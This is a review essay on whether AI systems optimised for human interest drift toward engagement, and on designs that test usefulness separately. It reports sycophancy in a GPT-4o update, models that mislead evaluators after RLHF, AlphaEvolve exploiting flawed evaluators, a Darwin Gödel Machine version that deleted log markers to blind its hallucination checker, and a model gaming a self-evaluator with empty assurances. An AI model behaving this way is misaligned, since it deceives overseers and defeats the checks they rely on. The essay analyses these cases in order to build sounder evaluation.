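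One model answered questions about long passages and argued for its answers, and another wrote short programs. Evaluators had three minutes to check an answer or ten minutes to check a program, and earned more if they judged correctly. The table shows how often they accepted wrong outputs, using only problems that the model got wrong both before and after training.

| Task and reward | Wrong outputs accepted before | After | Change in overall approval |
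|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, general preferences | 46.7% | 70.2% | +9.4 points |
| Questions, judgements of similar answers | 41.0% | 65.1% | +6.0 points |
| Programs, passing two simple tests | 29.6% | 47.9% | +14.3 points |

Correctness barely improved. The trained model invented more plausible evidence for its wrong answers, and its faulty programs were harder to read but more often passed the tests that evaluators wrote.

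In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll found serious problems in the code. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, but the model received fewer than 500 during training. They estimate that 86–88% of the questions were impossible to answer from what remained. The reward model received none of the passage, so it could score an argument only on how good it sounded.

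They repeated the training for the first row of the table with the full passages, a newer model and some other changes. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, where guessing would give 50%. When they cut the passages again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed near chance without falling as it had in the original setup, so the cuts don't fully explain the original result. They did not repeat the human evaluations or retrain the models in the other two rows, though they found that about a third of the programming problems had also been cut short.

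Chandna and colleagues still think that training on human feedback creates an incentive for models to mislead people. Carroll also helped lead the study with simulated users. In a reply published with *Do Language Models Really Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF?*, Wen and colleagues stand by their conclusion. They say that many companies train on shortened texts, and that a reward model that isn't shown the passage resembles a person who has no time to read it.

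The experiment therefore provides little evidence about RLHF in which both the model and its judge have the information they need. It is still reasonable evidence for the narrower claim that training rewards whatever sounds convincing when neither can find out what is correct. Judges of untested research ideas often can't find out which ones are correct.

### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it three days later because it was too sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

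The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI considers this signal often useful because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But the update also changed how the model used memory and recent data, among other things. Each change looked beneficial by itself. OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy, and that user feedback probably amplified the shift. It didn't publish an experiment that separates the causes, so it is unclear how much of the problem came from the ratings.

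The release process shows how attention can mislead a company. The update did well in OpenAI's automatic tests, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and released the update because of the positive signals from users. Users' preference for agreeable answers could therefore influence both the model's training and the test meant to catch mistakes in that training.

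In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give more weight to long-term satisfaction. Measuring long-term satisfaction requires asking people later.

Feedback is probably not the only source of sycophancy. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) reviews evidence that some models are sycophantic before any training on feedback, although one attempt to confirm this on OpenAI's models failed. It also cites an analysis of human preference data in which agreement with the user's views was among the best predictors of which answer people chose. Training on such choices would strengthen sycophancy regardless of where it began.

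People may also come to rely on models that flatter them. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) reports that eleven models endorsed users' actions 50% more often than people did, even when users described deceiving or manipulating someone. In two experiments, 1,604 people discussed personal disputes with an AI. Sycophantic answers made them less willing to put things right with the other person but increased their trust in the model. A company that judged those answers by trust or return visits would count them as an improvement.

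## Whether interestingness objectives become engagement objectives

A system that pursues what people find interesting could end up pursuing whatever holds their attention. Its interest objective would then have become an engagement objective, even if nobody intended this. The argument that such drift will happen has four steps:

1. Models of interestingness learn from records of what people paid attention to, so their scores partly measure attention.
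2. A system optimised against such a model finds outputs that the model overrates, including some that attract people without benefiting them.
3. People's tastes adapt to the system's outputs, so new data about their interests seem to confirm its choices.
4. Developers who earn money from attention have little reason to correct the drift.

Learning an interestingness objective from human attention and then optimising for it could cause drift towards engagement on its own. Changing tastes and commercial pressure would make that drift stronger and harder to notice.

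### Learning interest from attention

Researchers usually infer interest from what people click on, cite or single out. Gangloff calls the theorems that mathematicians single out a "coarse and noisy trace" of what they value. If people also single out whatever is already famous, a model trained on their choices will learn what is famous as well as what is interesting.

Gangloff tested whether a language-model judge could recognise a research paper's main results only because they were in its training data. The judge did no worse on 1,418 papers posted after its release than on papers from 2010 to 2018, so it wasn't relying on memory.

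Citations are harder to interpret. Using 4,244 papers, Gangloff tried to predict which results later authors would cite by number. Predictions based on whether a result appeared in the introduction and whether it was a theorem, a lemma or something else had an AUROC of 0.625, where guessing gives 0.5. Combining the judge with the features of the result gave 0.601. Authors may know which of their results matter most, or readers may cite the results they see first, and citation counts are consistent with both explanations.

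People's choices can also reflect usefulness that a language model misses. Contributors to the mathematics library Mathlib list the main definitions in each file. How much a definition was later used predicted moderately well whether they had listed it (0.677), while the language model judge did little better than guessing (0.549).

Some interest signals, such as solve rates and learning progress, come from the system's own results and use no attention data. *Interestingness as an Inductive Heuristic for Future Compression Progress* proposes using a system's past progress to forecast what it will learn, before it commits much computing time. For these signals, the argument that interestingness objectives drift into engagement objectives fails at its first step, unless human taste enters another way, such as through the instructions to a proposer.

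### Selecting for usefulness plus appeal

Even a score that contains some usefulness can mostly select for something else. Let the interest score be $S = U + A$, where $U$ is an output's usefulness and $A$ is its appeal, meaning anything that raises the score without bringing a benefit. Suppose, with invented numbers, that both follow bell curves with an average of zero, and that usefulness has a variance of 1 and appeal a variance of 9. If their correlation is $\rho$, usefulness makes up this share of any gain in the score from selection:

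$$\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(U,S)}{\mathrm{Var}(S)} = \frac{1+3\rho}{10+6\rho}.$$

The table shows the effect of keeping the highest-scoring one in a thousand outputs. When usefulness and appeal are independent, usefulness accounts for only a tenth of the gain.

| Correlation between usefulness and appeal | Usefulness as a share of the gain | Average usefulness of the outputs kept (standard deviations) |
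|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 19% | +2.3 |
| 0 | 10% | +1.1 |
| −1/3 | 0% | 0 |
| −0.5 | −7% | −0.6 |

Selecting on usefulness alone would give +3.4. Selecting on the score raises appeal by more than three of its own standard deviations in every row, so the outputs will be much more appealing whether or not they are more useful.

When the qualities are independent, selection still increases usefulness, though inefficiently. It lowers usefulness only if the correlation between them is below −1/3. Wang and colleagues describe a strict definition of reward hacking, from Skalse and colleagues, which covers only cases where optimising the proxy lowers the true reward. By that definition, the first two rows of the table show no reward hacking, although most of the system's gain is in appeal.

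The threshold depends on how widely the two qualities vary. In general, selection lowers usefulness when

$$\rho < -\frac{\sigma_U}{\sigma_A},$$

where $\sigma_U$ and $\sigma_A$ are the standard deviations. If appeal varied ten times as widely as usefulness, a correlation just below −0.1 would be enough. The sign of the correlation seems to differ between settings. Han and colleagues found that hearts and helpfulness usually went together in a chatbot's replies, while Milli and colleagues found that Twitter's ranking favoured political tweets that people said they wanted less.

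A designer could try to make the judge give less weight to appeal by improving its instructions. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes six rounds of adjusting a judge on a small benchmark. Four rounds of changing the content of its marking criteria made no progress, and the only gain came from fixing the order of its output. The paper concludes that a system will tend to satisfy a reward signal instead of the true objective if the signal is learnable and easier to satisfy. One judge on one benchmark is weak evidence for such a general rule, but the second condition is useful because it implies that drift is more likely where making an output appealing takes less work than making it useful.

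### Qualities that the score leaves out

The variance example assumes a fixed pool of outputs. A system that can change its outputs may give up usefulness to gain appeal. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) prove in *Consequences of Misaligned AI* that, under certain conditions, this loss of usefulness has no limit.

In their model, the state of the world has $L$ attributes that a person values, and the person's utility $U(s)$ rises with each attribute. Resources are limited, so only states with $C(s) \le 0$ are possible, where $C$ also rises with each attribute. The system is given a proxy that depends on fewer than $L$ of the attributes and maximises it within the resource limit.

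In their example, the designer of a content recommendation system cares about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Utility is the sum of these four attributes, and the sum of their squares can't exceed 100. Revenue is easy to measure, engagement quality and diversity are harder to measure, and well-being is extremely hard to measure. The designer includes only revenue and engagement quality in the proxy.

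Suppose revenue and engagement quality start at 1, and diversity and well-being at 7. (These starting values are invented.) Optimising the proxy helps at first:

| Stage | Revenue and engagement quality, each | Diversity and well-being, each | Proxy | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Middle | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| End | 7.1 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

The proxy rises throughout, but utility peaks and then falls below its starting value. Someone who checked the system halfway through would conclude that the proxy worked.

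The theorem says that utility can end up below any level $u$, however low. Besides the features of the model, it requires two conditions:

- For every $u$, the states that are possible and have a utility of at least $u$ form a compact set. Roughly, changing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or worse than $u$. Diminishing returns can produce this condition.
- At least one attribute outside the proxy can fall far enough.

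The proof starts from the state with the highest proxy score among those with a utility of at least $u$. Lowering an omitted attribute slightly and spending the freed resources on an attribute in the proxy raises the proxy score. The new state must have a utility below $u$, because no state with a utility of at least $u$ scores higher than the first. A system that optimises the proxy completely will therefore end up with a utility below $u$.

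This result assumes that lowering an attribute always frees resources. In the recommendation example, lowering an attribute below zero doesn't free resources, because the square of a negative number is positive, so the loss is limited. The theorem also describes only the end point of complete optimisation. It doesn't show how soon the damage starts, and a system that stops optimising early may do only good.

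The theorem suggests how a negative correlation could arise for interest scores. Some improvements, such as clearer writing, may make a research idea both more appealing and more useful. Once a system has made all of these, it has to divide limited resources between appeal and usefulness, so time spent making an idea sound exciting is no longer available for checking it. *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (2026) proves a related result. From five assumptions, including limited resources, it shows that an optimised agent puts too little effort into qualities that its evaluation doesn't cover. This result doesn't depend on running the optimisation for ever, but its conclusion about harm is weaker, because too little effort need not make things worse than before.

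Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also show two ways to avoid the loss. The system can hold the omitted attributes constant, or the designer can keep updating the proxy to cover whatever people currently care about most. Updating is guaranteed to help only if the system changes the world slowly compared with the updates and doesn't destroy resources without improving the proxy. Without such limits on its behaviour, the only guaranteed way to avoid a loss is to switch the system off at once.

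### Following interest without maximising it

Kenneth Stanley, who invented novelty search with Joel Lehman and helped create Picbreeder, rejects the idea that following interest means maximising anything. He explained why on Jim O'Shaughnessy's podcast, in *The Trap of the Objective (Ep. 288)*. Stanley was breeding variations of an alien's face on Picbreeder when its eyes moved down and began to look like wheels, and he went on to breed a car, which someone looking for a car would not have done by starting with a face. When his group went through the site's records, they found that almost every striking picture had ancestors that looked nothing like it.

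Stanley also denies that following interest is random. A person who finds something interesting is using everything they have learned, whereas someone with a distant goal has to guess about a future they know little about. He wants people to spend some resources on work without objectives, not to give up objectives altogether.

In Doom Debates' *Debate with a former OpenAI Research Team Lead* (2025), Stanley argued that even superintelligent AI won't be guided by goals. He expected such a system to have many interests and to avoid pursuing any to an extreme, because that would mean neglecting the others. He didn't claim that this would make it safe, and called open-endedness a different kind of danger.

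Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem doesn't apply if nothing is maximised. Stanley's description fits a person browsing Picbreeder, who can change their mind at every step. It fits much less well when a program ranks a thousand candidates by a fixed interest score and breeds from the best, because that program is maximising the score. When Earle and colleagues replaced Picbreeder's users with Gemini, under some settings part of the archive filled with patterns that no person could interpret.

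A designer can also keep optimisation pressure low by using a frozen judge only as a filter. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), AI agents searched for ways to make a language model less sycophantic or less inclined to seek power. In one version, an agent could train a model with its proposed method only if Claude Sonnet 5 rated the proposal above 60 for surprise. Benchmarks, not the judge, scored the results. The filtered search did better than an unfiltered one on sycophancy and equally well on power seeking. Its best methods were also rated more novel, but a model gave those ratings too, so the filter partly guaranteed this result.

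The agents could resubmit rejected proposals without limit, though each resubmission used one iteration. Repeated attempts can select for proposals that exploit the judge's errors. If a judge wrongly passes 5% of poor proposals, and its errors are independent, the chance that at least one of 20 poor proposals gets through is $1 - 0.95^{20}$, or 64%.

### Boredom and learnability

People get bored, which stops a system from holding their interest by repeating itself but does less to stop it from relying on appeal. A soap opera, for example, keeps surprising its viewers, and regular viewers predict the plot better than newcomers do. It could therefore come close to meeting Hughes and colleagues' two conditions, novelty and learnability, while teaching people little except its own plot.

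Learnability gives more protection if the designer decides what counts as learning. Mittal and Gupta (2026), in *Signed Compression Progress on a Sealed Audit is Goodhart-Resistant*, reward a system when its error on a fixed, hidden test falls and penalise it when the error rises. As with other measures of learning progress, the intermediate terms cancel, so the total reward equals the total improvement on the test.

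A real test has a limited number of questions, so the measured error will differ from the true one. If the difference is never more than $\Delta$, then

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}\hat r_t \le \mathcal{E}(\theta_0)-\mathcal{E}(\theta_T)+2\Delta.$$

Here $\hat r_t$ is the reward at step $t$, and $\mathcal{E}(\theta_0)$ and $\mathcal{E}(\theta_T)$ are the true errors before and after training. The measurement can be wrong by $\Delta$ at both the start and the end, so the total measurement error can reach $2\Delta$, however long training lasts.

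Mittal and Gupta tested this with 24 kinds of learnable grid puzzle and 8 kinds of pure noise. A system rewarded for prediction error spent 50% of its training on noise, versus 22% with the hidden test. Its accuracy on the puzzles was 33.8%, versus 38.7% with the hidden test. Choosing puzzles at random gave 37.6%, so the hidden test's advantage came mainly from avoiding a bad reward.

The guarantee fails if the system chooses its own test data. In one experiment, this overstated progress about fortyfold. The guarantee also failed when an attacker could query the same test repeatedly and see exact scores, but rounding the scores or drawing fresh questions kept the error within the limit. Even when it holds, the guarantee doesn't ensure that the test is worth passing, so a system could be rewarded for real progress on a hidden test of celebrity gossip.

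In many training loops, the outputs go to a learning system rather than a person. A proposer that writes Lean theorems for a solver gains nothing by making them entertaining. Such loops still go wrong, as when Bailey and colleagues' proposer filled its theorems with "or", but those theorems would not hold anyone's attention. Optimising against a judge's errors can therefore produce confusing or worthless outputs that bore people. It leads towards engagement only when the judge overrates the things that attract people.

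### Outputs that change people's tastes

A human audience's tastes may change in response to what the system produces. *Safety Must Precede the Deployment of Open-Ended AI Agents* (Sheth, Wehner and colleagues, 2026) includes this among seven risks of open-ended AI.

| Risk | How it arises |
|---|---|
| Unpredictability | Later outputs become harder to predict by design, so people can't foresee which will do harm |
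| Less control | Guidance that works early on may stop working as the system and its environment change |
| Changing alignment | Outputs that match human values at one time don't guarantee that later ones will |
| Poor traceability | Small differences grow, so people struggle to reproduce or explain a result |
| Wasted resources | A system may run for a long time before it finds anything useful; FunSearch, a program-writing system, took about a million iterations to find a useful rule for packing bins |
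| Social and human risks | Outputs may mislead people, reshape their values or reduce their influence over progress, and nobody may be clearly responsible |
| Unavoidable trade-offs | Speed, novelty and safety can't all be as high as possible at once |

Misleading outputs are the first of two social risks directly relevant to drift. Sheth and colleagues warn that a model of interestingness may not match human values, so a system may produce things that are novel but uninformative, misleading or repetitive. As outputs become more complex, people find them harder to evaluate and may mistake them for progress.

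The other is that long exposure to such outputs could change what people value, so that their preferences adapt to a system that was supposed to adapt to them. Asking people what they find interesting would then no longer reveal the drift, because their answers would have changed too.

This position paper reports no experiment on either risk. Its evidence that systems learn to mislead evaluators is the study by Wen and colleagues, in which Chandna and colleagues found serious problems. *Boosting metacognition in entangled human-AI interaction to navigate cognitive-behavioral drift* (2026) suggests that people and AI could come to shape each other, because people's existing beliefs influence what they ask, they tend to trust the answers, and the system tailors its answers to them. This too is a conjecture about repeated use, and the paper does not measure whether people's tastes change.

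A system's choice of what to show people can shift the data even if their tastes stay the same. Suppose a system shows someone 90 puzzles and 10 proofs, and the person likes half of each, which gives 45 liked puzzles and 5 liked proofs. A developer who trains the next model on the number of likes will teach it that puzzles are nine times as interesting, while one who uses the rate of likes will find no difference. Anyone who claims that an AI system has changed people's tastes therefore has to rule out that it only changed what they were shown.

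### Who pays for attention

Ecoffet and colleagues also compare the designer of an open-ended search to the designer of a social media application. Designers of these applications often have a financial reason to reward attention. *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (2025) notes that video platforms optimise for long viewing to increase advertising revenue. In its mathematical model, a user's deliberate side decides whether to engage, and an impulsive side then takes over. The platform records only the decision to engage, and what the user consumes afterwards reveals nothing about their considered preferences.

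Investors can add to this pressure even when a founder is committed to following interest. Stanley co-founded Maven, a social network with no likes, upvotes or retweets, where people followed topics. According to Best of AI's *Newly launched social network Maven loses its co-founders*, a summary of a TechCrunch report, he stepped down three months after the public launch because Maven could not grow as fast as investors wanted. A young company can fail to grow for many reasons, so this doesn't show that Maven's design was at fault.

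Earning money from attention doesn't always conflict with other values. Stanford's institute for human-centred AI describes an experiment with a social media feed that moved strongly anti-democratic posts down or replaced them. People who saw this feed felt less hostility towards political opponents than those who saw a feed ranked by engagement, and they were just as engaged. A company could have adopted the change without an obvious loss of attention, at least during the experiment. The result concerns one kind of harmful post, and other changes might reduce engagement more.

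Many open-ended systems don't earn money from attention. A company that sells verified proofs gets paid for proofs that hold, so it has a reason to notice when its system starts producing theorems that only look exciting.

### When drift is likely

A direct test would train an open-ended system to optimise a model of human interest over a long period, and separately measure how useful its outputs were and how well they held people's attention. Drift would show up as attention rising while usefulness stalled or fell. Sheth and colleagues report no such test, and a brief search of preprints posted since June 2025 found none. The engagement experiments on chatbots come closest, but they used systems optimised for attention from the start, so they can't show that an interest objective turns into an engagement objective.

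Until someone runs that test, the case for drift rests on its separate steps. It is strongest when four conditions hold together. The first is that the interest signal comes from people's attention and developers keep updating it with reactions to the system's own outputs. The second is that appeal varies more than usefulness or is easier to produce. The third is that the system is trained or evolved to score highly, or gets unlimited attempts to pass a filter. The fourth is that nothing outside the score checks whether the outputs are useful. Income that depends on attention makes such a check less likely.

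An app that invents stories for its users and trains on how long they keep reading would meet most of these conditions, although its objective is already close to engagement. A more worrying case is a research assistant that trains itself to propose more ideas like the ones scientists open and save. Its developers would describe its goal as finding interesting research, and it could take months of experiments to discover that its ideas had become more attractive but no more likely to work.

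## Testing usefulness separately from interest

A system is less likely to start producing attractive but useless outputs if it uses interest only to choose what to try, and a separate test to choose what to keep. SOAR and CompassPlay applied this design to practice problems by measuring whether each one helped the solver with other problems that the designers cared about. The design works best where the test takes few resources and is hard to game, as is often the case in simulated robotics, mathematics and programming.

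### MAP-Elites

Quality-diversity search looks for many different solutions that are each good of their kind. *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites* (Mouret and Clune, 2015) describes a simple version called MAP-Elites. The designer chooses a measure of performance and a few features in which solutions should differ. For robot designs, performance might be speed, and the features might be height and weight. The program divides each feature into ranges to form a grid, and keeps the fastest robot found so far in each cell. This small grid uses invented speeds in metres per second.

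| | Light | Medium weight | Heavy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 1.4 | 1.1 | 0.6 |
| Medium height | 0.9 | 1.6 | empty |
| Tall | empty | 0.8 | 0.5 |

At each step, the program picks an occupied cell at random, makes a slightly altered copy of its robot, and measures the copy's speed, height and weight. Suppose it makes three copies in turn. The first is short and heavy with a speed of 0.4, which is slower than the robot already in its cell, so the program discards it. The second is light and of medium height, and its speed of 1.2 beats the 0.9 of the robot in its cell, so it replaces that robot. The third is tall and light with a speed of 0.2, but its cell is empty, so the program keeps it.

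A search for speed alone would probably have kept refining the robot at 1.6, while novelty search could have kept rewarding slow robots for small differences in height. MAP-Elites keeps a robot for being different only if its cell is empty. Otherwise, the robot must be faster than the one already there. A grid of nine cells can therefore reward novelty alone at most nine times. This prevents endless trivial variation, like that among the robots that left Lehman and Stanley's maze, but only because the designer decided beforehand which differences count.

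Slow robots can be worth keeping, because an altered copy of one may be the best in a distant cell. Mouret and Clune report that the best overall solution MAP-Elites finds also tends to be better than those found by leading search algorithms, although they released the paper as a draft with preliminary experiments.

### Minimal criteria

A designer who doesn't want robots that barely move can set a minimal criterion, a condition that every output must meet to survive. With a minimum speed of 0.3, the program would have rejected the tall, light robot.

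Some systems use a minimal criterion instead of a score. In minimal criterion coevolution, which Jonathan Brant and Kenneth Stanley introduced in 2017, mazes evolve together with the robots that run through them. A maze survives if at least one robot can solve it, and a robot survives if it can solve at least one maze. Robots gain nothing by exceeding this criterion, so the search favours extreme scores less. But such a low criterion guarantees very little. The tangled theorems full of "or" would meet a similar one, because the solver could sometimes prove them.

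### FunSearch

Program search uses a stricter test. A language model writes programs, a computer runs and scores them, and the model then writes more, using some of the best as examples. The model's judgement of what looks promising affects only which programs the computer tries.

*Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* (Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues, 2023) introduced FunSearch, a Google DeepMind system of this kind. People supply a scoring function and a program with one crucial part left to improve, and a language model rewrites that part. FunSearch discards programs that run too long or give invalid results. It keeps the rest in separate groups, called islands, so that one early success doesn't dominate the search. Every four hours it clears the worse half of the islands and restarts each with the best program from a surviving island.

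Its best-known result concerns cap sets. A cap set is a collection of lists of $n$ digits, where each digit is 0, 1 or 2, and no three different lists add up to a multiple of 3 in every position. With $n=2$, the lists 00, 01, 10 and 11 form a cap set. Including 22 would break this rule, because 00, 11 and 22 add up to 3 in both positions.

For $n=8$, FunSearch found a cap set of 512 lists, larger than any known before. Only 4 of 140 runs succeeded. The low success rate matters little when the test is exact. A computer can check all of the roughly 22 million groups of three lists, so nobody has to trust the model.

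Bin packing, the problem of fitting items that arrive one at a time into as few bins as possible, has a weaker test, because the score measures only how well a packing rule does on particular examples. Romera-Paredes and colleagues therefore evolved rules on one set of examples and tested them on others. On four standard test sets, FunSearch's rule used 2.5–5.3% more bins than a theoretical minimum, compared with 4.9–6.1% more for a common rule that puts each item in the fullest bin with room for it. FunSearch's lead was largest on problems with many more items than those it had trained on, so it had not merely adapted to its training examples.

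### AlphaEvolve and the results of 2026

AlphaEvolve, FunSearch's successor, can rewrite whole programs and optimise several scores at once. According to *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026), it keeps its programs varied with methods such as islands or MAP-Elites, using features like program length.

Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) reports that its system matched the best known solutions to about 75% of more than 50 open mathematical problems and improved on 20%. The system found a way to multiply two 4×4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, beating a method from 1969. *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026) counts 14 improvements and 38 matches across 54 matrix sizes. AlphaEvolve also wrote a scheduling rule that recovers 0.7% of Google's computing capacity. Algebra can confirm the matrix method exactly, but the evidence for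 the scheduling rule is its performance in Google's data centres.

Other systems can sometimes prove that a result checked only on examples holds in general. In *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025) tried AlphaEvolve on 67 problems. In one, it searched for small sets of points that contain a line in every direction, and its evaluator could test a construction only for particular prime numbers. A second system, Deep Think, proved that the construction worked in general, and a third, AlphaProof, translated the proof into Lean.

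By May 2026 the system had many more uses. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) reports that it helped solve some of Paul Erdős's problems and improved the known bounds on Ramsey numbers, a classic subject in combinatorics. It cut errors in detecting genetic variants by 30%. It also improved a model that plans the flow of power through electricity grids, raising the share of cases in which the model found a workable plan from 14% to over 88%. *New Bounds for Zarankiewicz Numbers via Reinforced LLM Evolutionary Search* (2026) used a similar method to search for grids of zeros and ones that contain as many ones as possible without a forbidden pattern. A computer can again check these grids exactly. In July 2026 Google made AlphaEvolve generally available to customers, according to an update to *AlphaEvolve on Google Cloud* (Vuskovic and Nawalgaria, 2025).

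A better score doesn't always come from a new idea. In *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?*, Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026) examined 121 runs of four similar systems. They took programs from partway through the mathematical runs and tuned only their numerical settings, with 24 trials each. Of 15 tuned programs they compared with the final winner of the same run, 13 matched or beat it. Much of the later progress in those runs was therefore no better than tuning. The results are just as useful, but someone looking for new ideas would have used a lot of computing without getting any.

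### Searches that beat the test

Optimising a system to pass a test also rewards it for exploiting the test's flaws. Georgiev and colleagues saw AlphaEvolve exploit flaws in their evaluators and called this a "cheating phenomenon". One cause was that some evaluators checked a condition at a limited number of points when it had to hold everywhere. Suppose a function must never be negative, and the evaluator checks it at every thousandth between 0 and 1. The function $\cos(2000\pi x)$ passes because it equals 1 at all of those points, but it equals −1 halfway between them.

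A test can also be accurate but too narrow. Pelleriti and colleagues took programs that had done well on a programming contest's public tests and rescored them on its private tests. Two of the four systems had overfitted on at least 30% of their problems, so their public gains didn't carry over. On one problem, a program's public score rose while its private result fell by 1,610 rating points. Regular checks on data the system never sees would expose this, but *CVEvolve* (2026) notes that such systems typically don't include them.

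The clearest case of a system beating its test comes from the Darwin Gödel Machine, a coding agent that rewrites its own code (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025). It keeps an archive of its versions and picks a parent from them, favouring those with high scores and few offspring. The parent proposes and makes a change to its own code, and the new version attempts a set of programming tasks. The underlying language model stays the same. A new version enters the archive if it meets the minimal criterion of running and still being able to edit code.

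Over 80 rounds, the share of tasks solved on SWE-bench, a collection of real software problems, rose from 20% to 50%. Two of the best version's ancestors had scored worse than their own parents, so a rule that kept only improvements would never have produced it. The best version also solved 28.9% of the tasks in Polyglot, a separate test in several programming languages, compared with 14.2% for the original agent. Polyglot was not used to select that version, so the gains did not come only from exploiting SWE-bench.

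Another experiment aimed to stop the language model from hallucinating that it had used a software tool. The agent's code put special markers in its log whenever the model actually used a tool. If the model copied these markers into its own text, a checker counted this as a hallucination. One version scored 1.67 out of 2 without cheating. Another scored 2 after only two changes, because it had removed the markers from the log despite instructions not to change them. Without the markers, the checker couldn't detect hallucinations, so the model could go on inventing tool use.

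Zhang and colleagues found that cheating was more common when the agent could see the checker's code, but hiding the code did not prevent it, because the agent still controlled the log that the checker relied on. Anyone choosing by score would have preferred the version that cheated. A safe design therefore has to keep both the test and the evidence it relies on out of the system's reach. This will get harder as systems gain control over more of their own code. In the original Darwin Gödel Machine, the rules for choosing parents and keeping the archive were fixed. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) describes newer systems, such as Hyperagents, that can also edit the procedure they use to modify themselves.

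### True answers for a few examples

A reliable test may be too expensive to apply to every output. Rentschler and Roberts (2026) investigated whether testing a few outputs is enough in *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*. Their method, RLME, trains a language model without known correct answers. An evaluator reads each solution and answers a general question, such as "Is the answer correct?" The reward is the logarithm of the probability $p$ that the evaluator gives to "Yes". In the main experiment, a small model learned to solve school mathematics problems and served as its own evaluator.

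At first this worked about as well as training on the true answers, and accuracy rose from about 30% to over 90%. When training continued, accuracy collapsed while the reward kept rising. The model had learned to give wrong solutions with empty assurances, such as "the only logical conclusion is that this is the correct answer", and to repeat its final answer over and over. Averaging the verdicts of four different models didn't prevent the collapse, because the model being trained found wording that most of them accepted.

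Rentschler and Roberts then showed the evaluator the true answers to some of the problems. Accuracy stayed stable with answers to 10% of them and fell only slightly with answers to 1%.

The logarithm may help to explain why so few were enough. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a correct solution always gets $p = 0.9$. A wrong solution full of assurances gets 0.99 from an evaluator that doesn't know the answer and 0.001 from one that does. If the evaluator knows the answers to a share $f$ of the problems, cheating pays on average only when

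$$(1-f)\,\ln\frac{0.99}{0.9} \;>\; f\,\ln\frac{0.9}{0.001},$$

which means when $f$ is below about 1.4%. If the reward were $p$ itself, cheating would pay until $f$ reached about 9%. The logarithm makes a rare exposure very costly.

The model also could not tell which problems came with answers, because the answers appeared only in the evaluator's instructions. If it could have, it might have solved those problems properly and cheated on the rest, much as Williams and colleagues' chatbots manipulated only the users who rewarded manipulation.

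Each problem in school mathematics has one right answer that takes no effort to look up, but getting true answers for even a small share of research ideas takes a lot of work. At the average of 103 hours per idea in Si and colleagues' study, testing 1% of 10,000 ideas would take 10,300 hours, or about five years of full-time work for one person.

### Novelty budgets and constrained exploration

Sheth and colleagues propose limiting where an open-ended system searches, as well as checking what it finds. In constrained exploration, the system stays within a set distance of behaviour already known to be safe. Novelty and complexity budgets limit how much, or how quickly, successive outputs can change, so that people can keep up. Sheth and colleagues offer these as directions for research and did not test them.

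Other researchers have tried parts of constrained exploration. Some reinforcement learning methods reject actions likely to be unsafe, but most assume a fixed task. *Interactive Constrained MAP-Elites* (Alvarez, Dahlskog and colleagues, 2020) evaluates a constrained version of MAP-Elites, though not as a safety measure. Sheth and colleagues cite no trial of a novelty budget. The closest thing to a complexity budget in practice may be the Guide in Self-Guided Self-Play, which rejected very complex conclusions and helped the solver slightly.

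A limit on how much each output may differ from the last doesn't limit the total change. If the limit is 0.1, a thousand steps can take the system a distance of 100 from where it began. A fixed boundary around safe behaviour would limit the total, but a system inside it will eventually run out of novel outputs. People would have to keep moving the boundary outwards, which requires a test of safety.

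Small changes can also do harm. The Darwin Gödel Machine got around its checker with a short edit to one file, which a budget on edit size would probably have allowed. The best argument for such budgets is that people can review short edits more easily than long ones.

### Work without an early test

All of these designs need a test that gives results soon enough to guide the search. *The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research* points out that complex biology, clinical medicine and social science often lack tests that are cheap, clear and reliable. Even in mathematics, a good test can take a long time to write. Georgiev and colleagues usually set up a problem in a few hours or less, but *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) describes experts who spent many months finding the constraints and scores that would lead AlphaEvolve to valid solutions.

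AI systems can now do more of the work that has a clear test. In 2023, Romera-Paredes and colleagues considered theorem proving unsuitable for FunSearch because it was unclear how to score partial progress towards a proof. In 2026, as Gangloff notes, an internal OpenAI model disproved Erdős's unit distance conjecture, and Claude formalised Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean in eleven days. In both cases, people had already stated the goal.

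No comparable test exists for the choice of questions and definitions. A definition is neither true nor false, and its value may depend on theorems that nobody will prove for decades. Basic research has the same problem when its applications come long after the discovery.

Later use could serve as a delayed test of usefulness, but it measures something different from interest. Gangloff found that how heavily later proofs used a theorem only weakly predicted whether mathematicians had singled it out (AUROC 0.58 to 0.63). A system that kept only heavily used results would discard many that mathematicians consider important.

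Requiring every output to pass an early test would eliminate some of the most valuable work. A designer can reserve part of the computing budget for ideas that can't be tested yet, and label them as untested so that neither people nor later training runs treat them as results. Nobody can calculate the right size for that reserve in advance, because its benefits may take decades to appear.

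## Correcting the interest signal with considered human judgement

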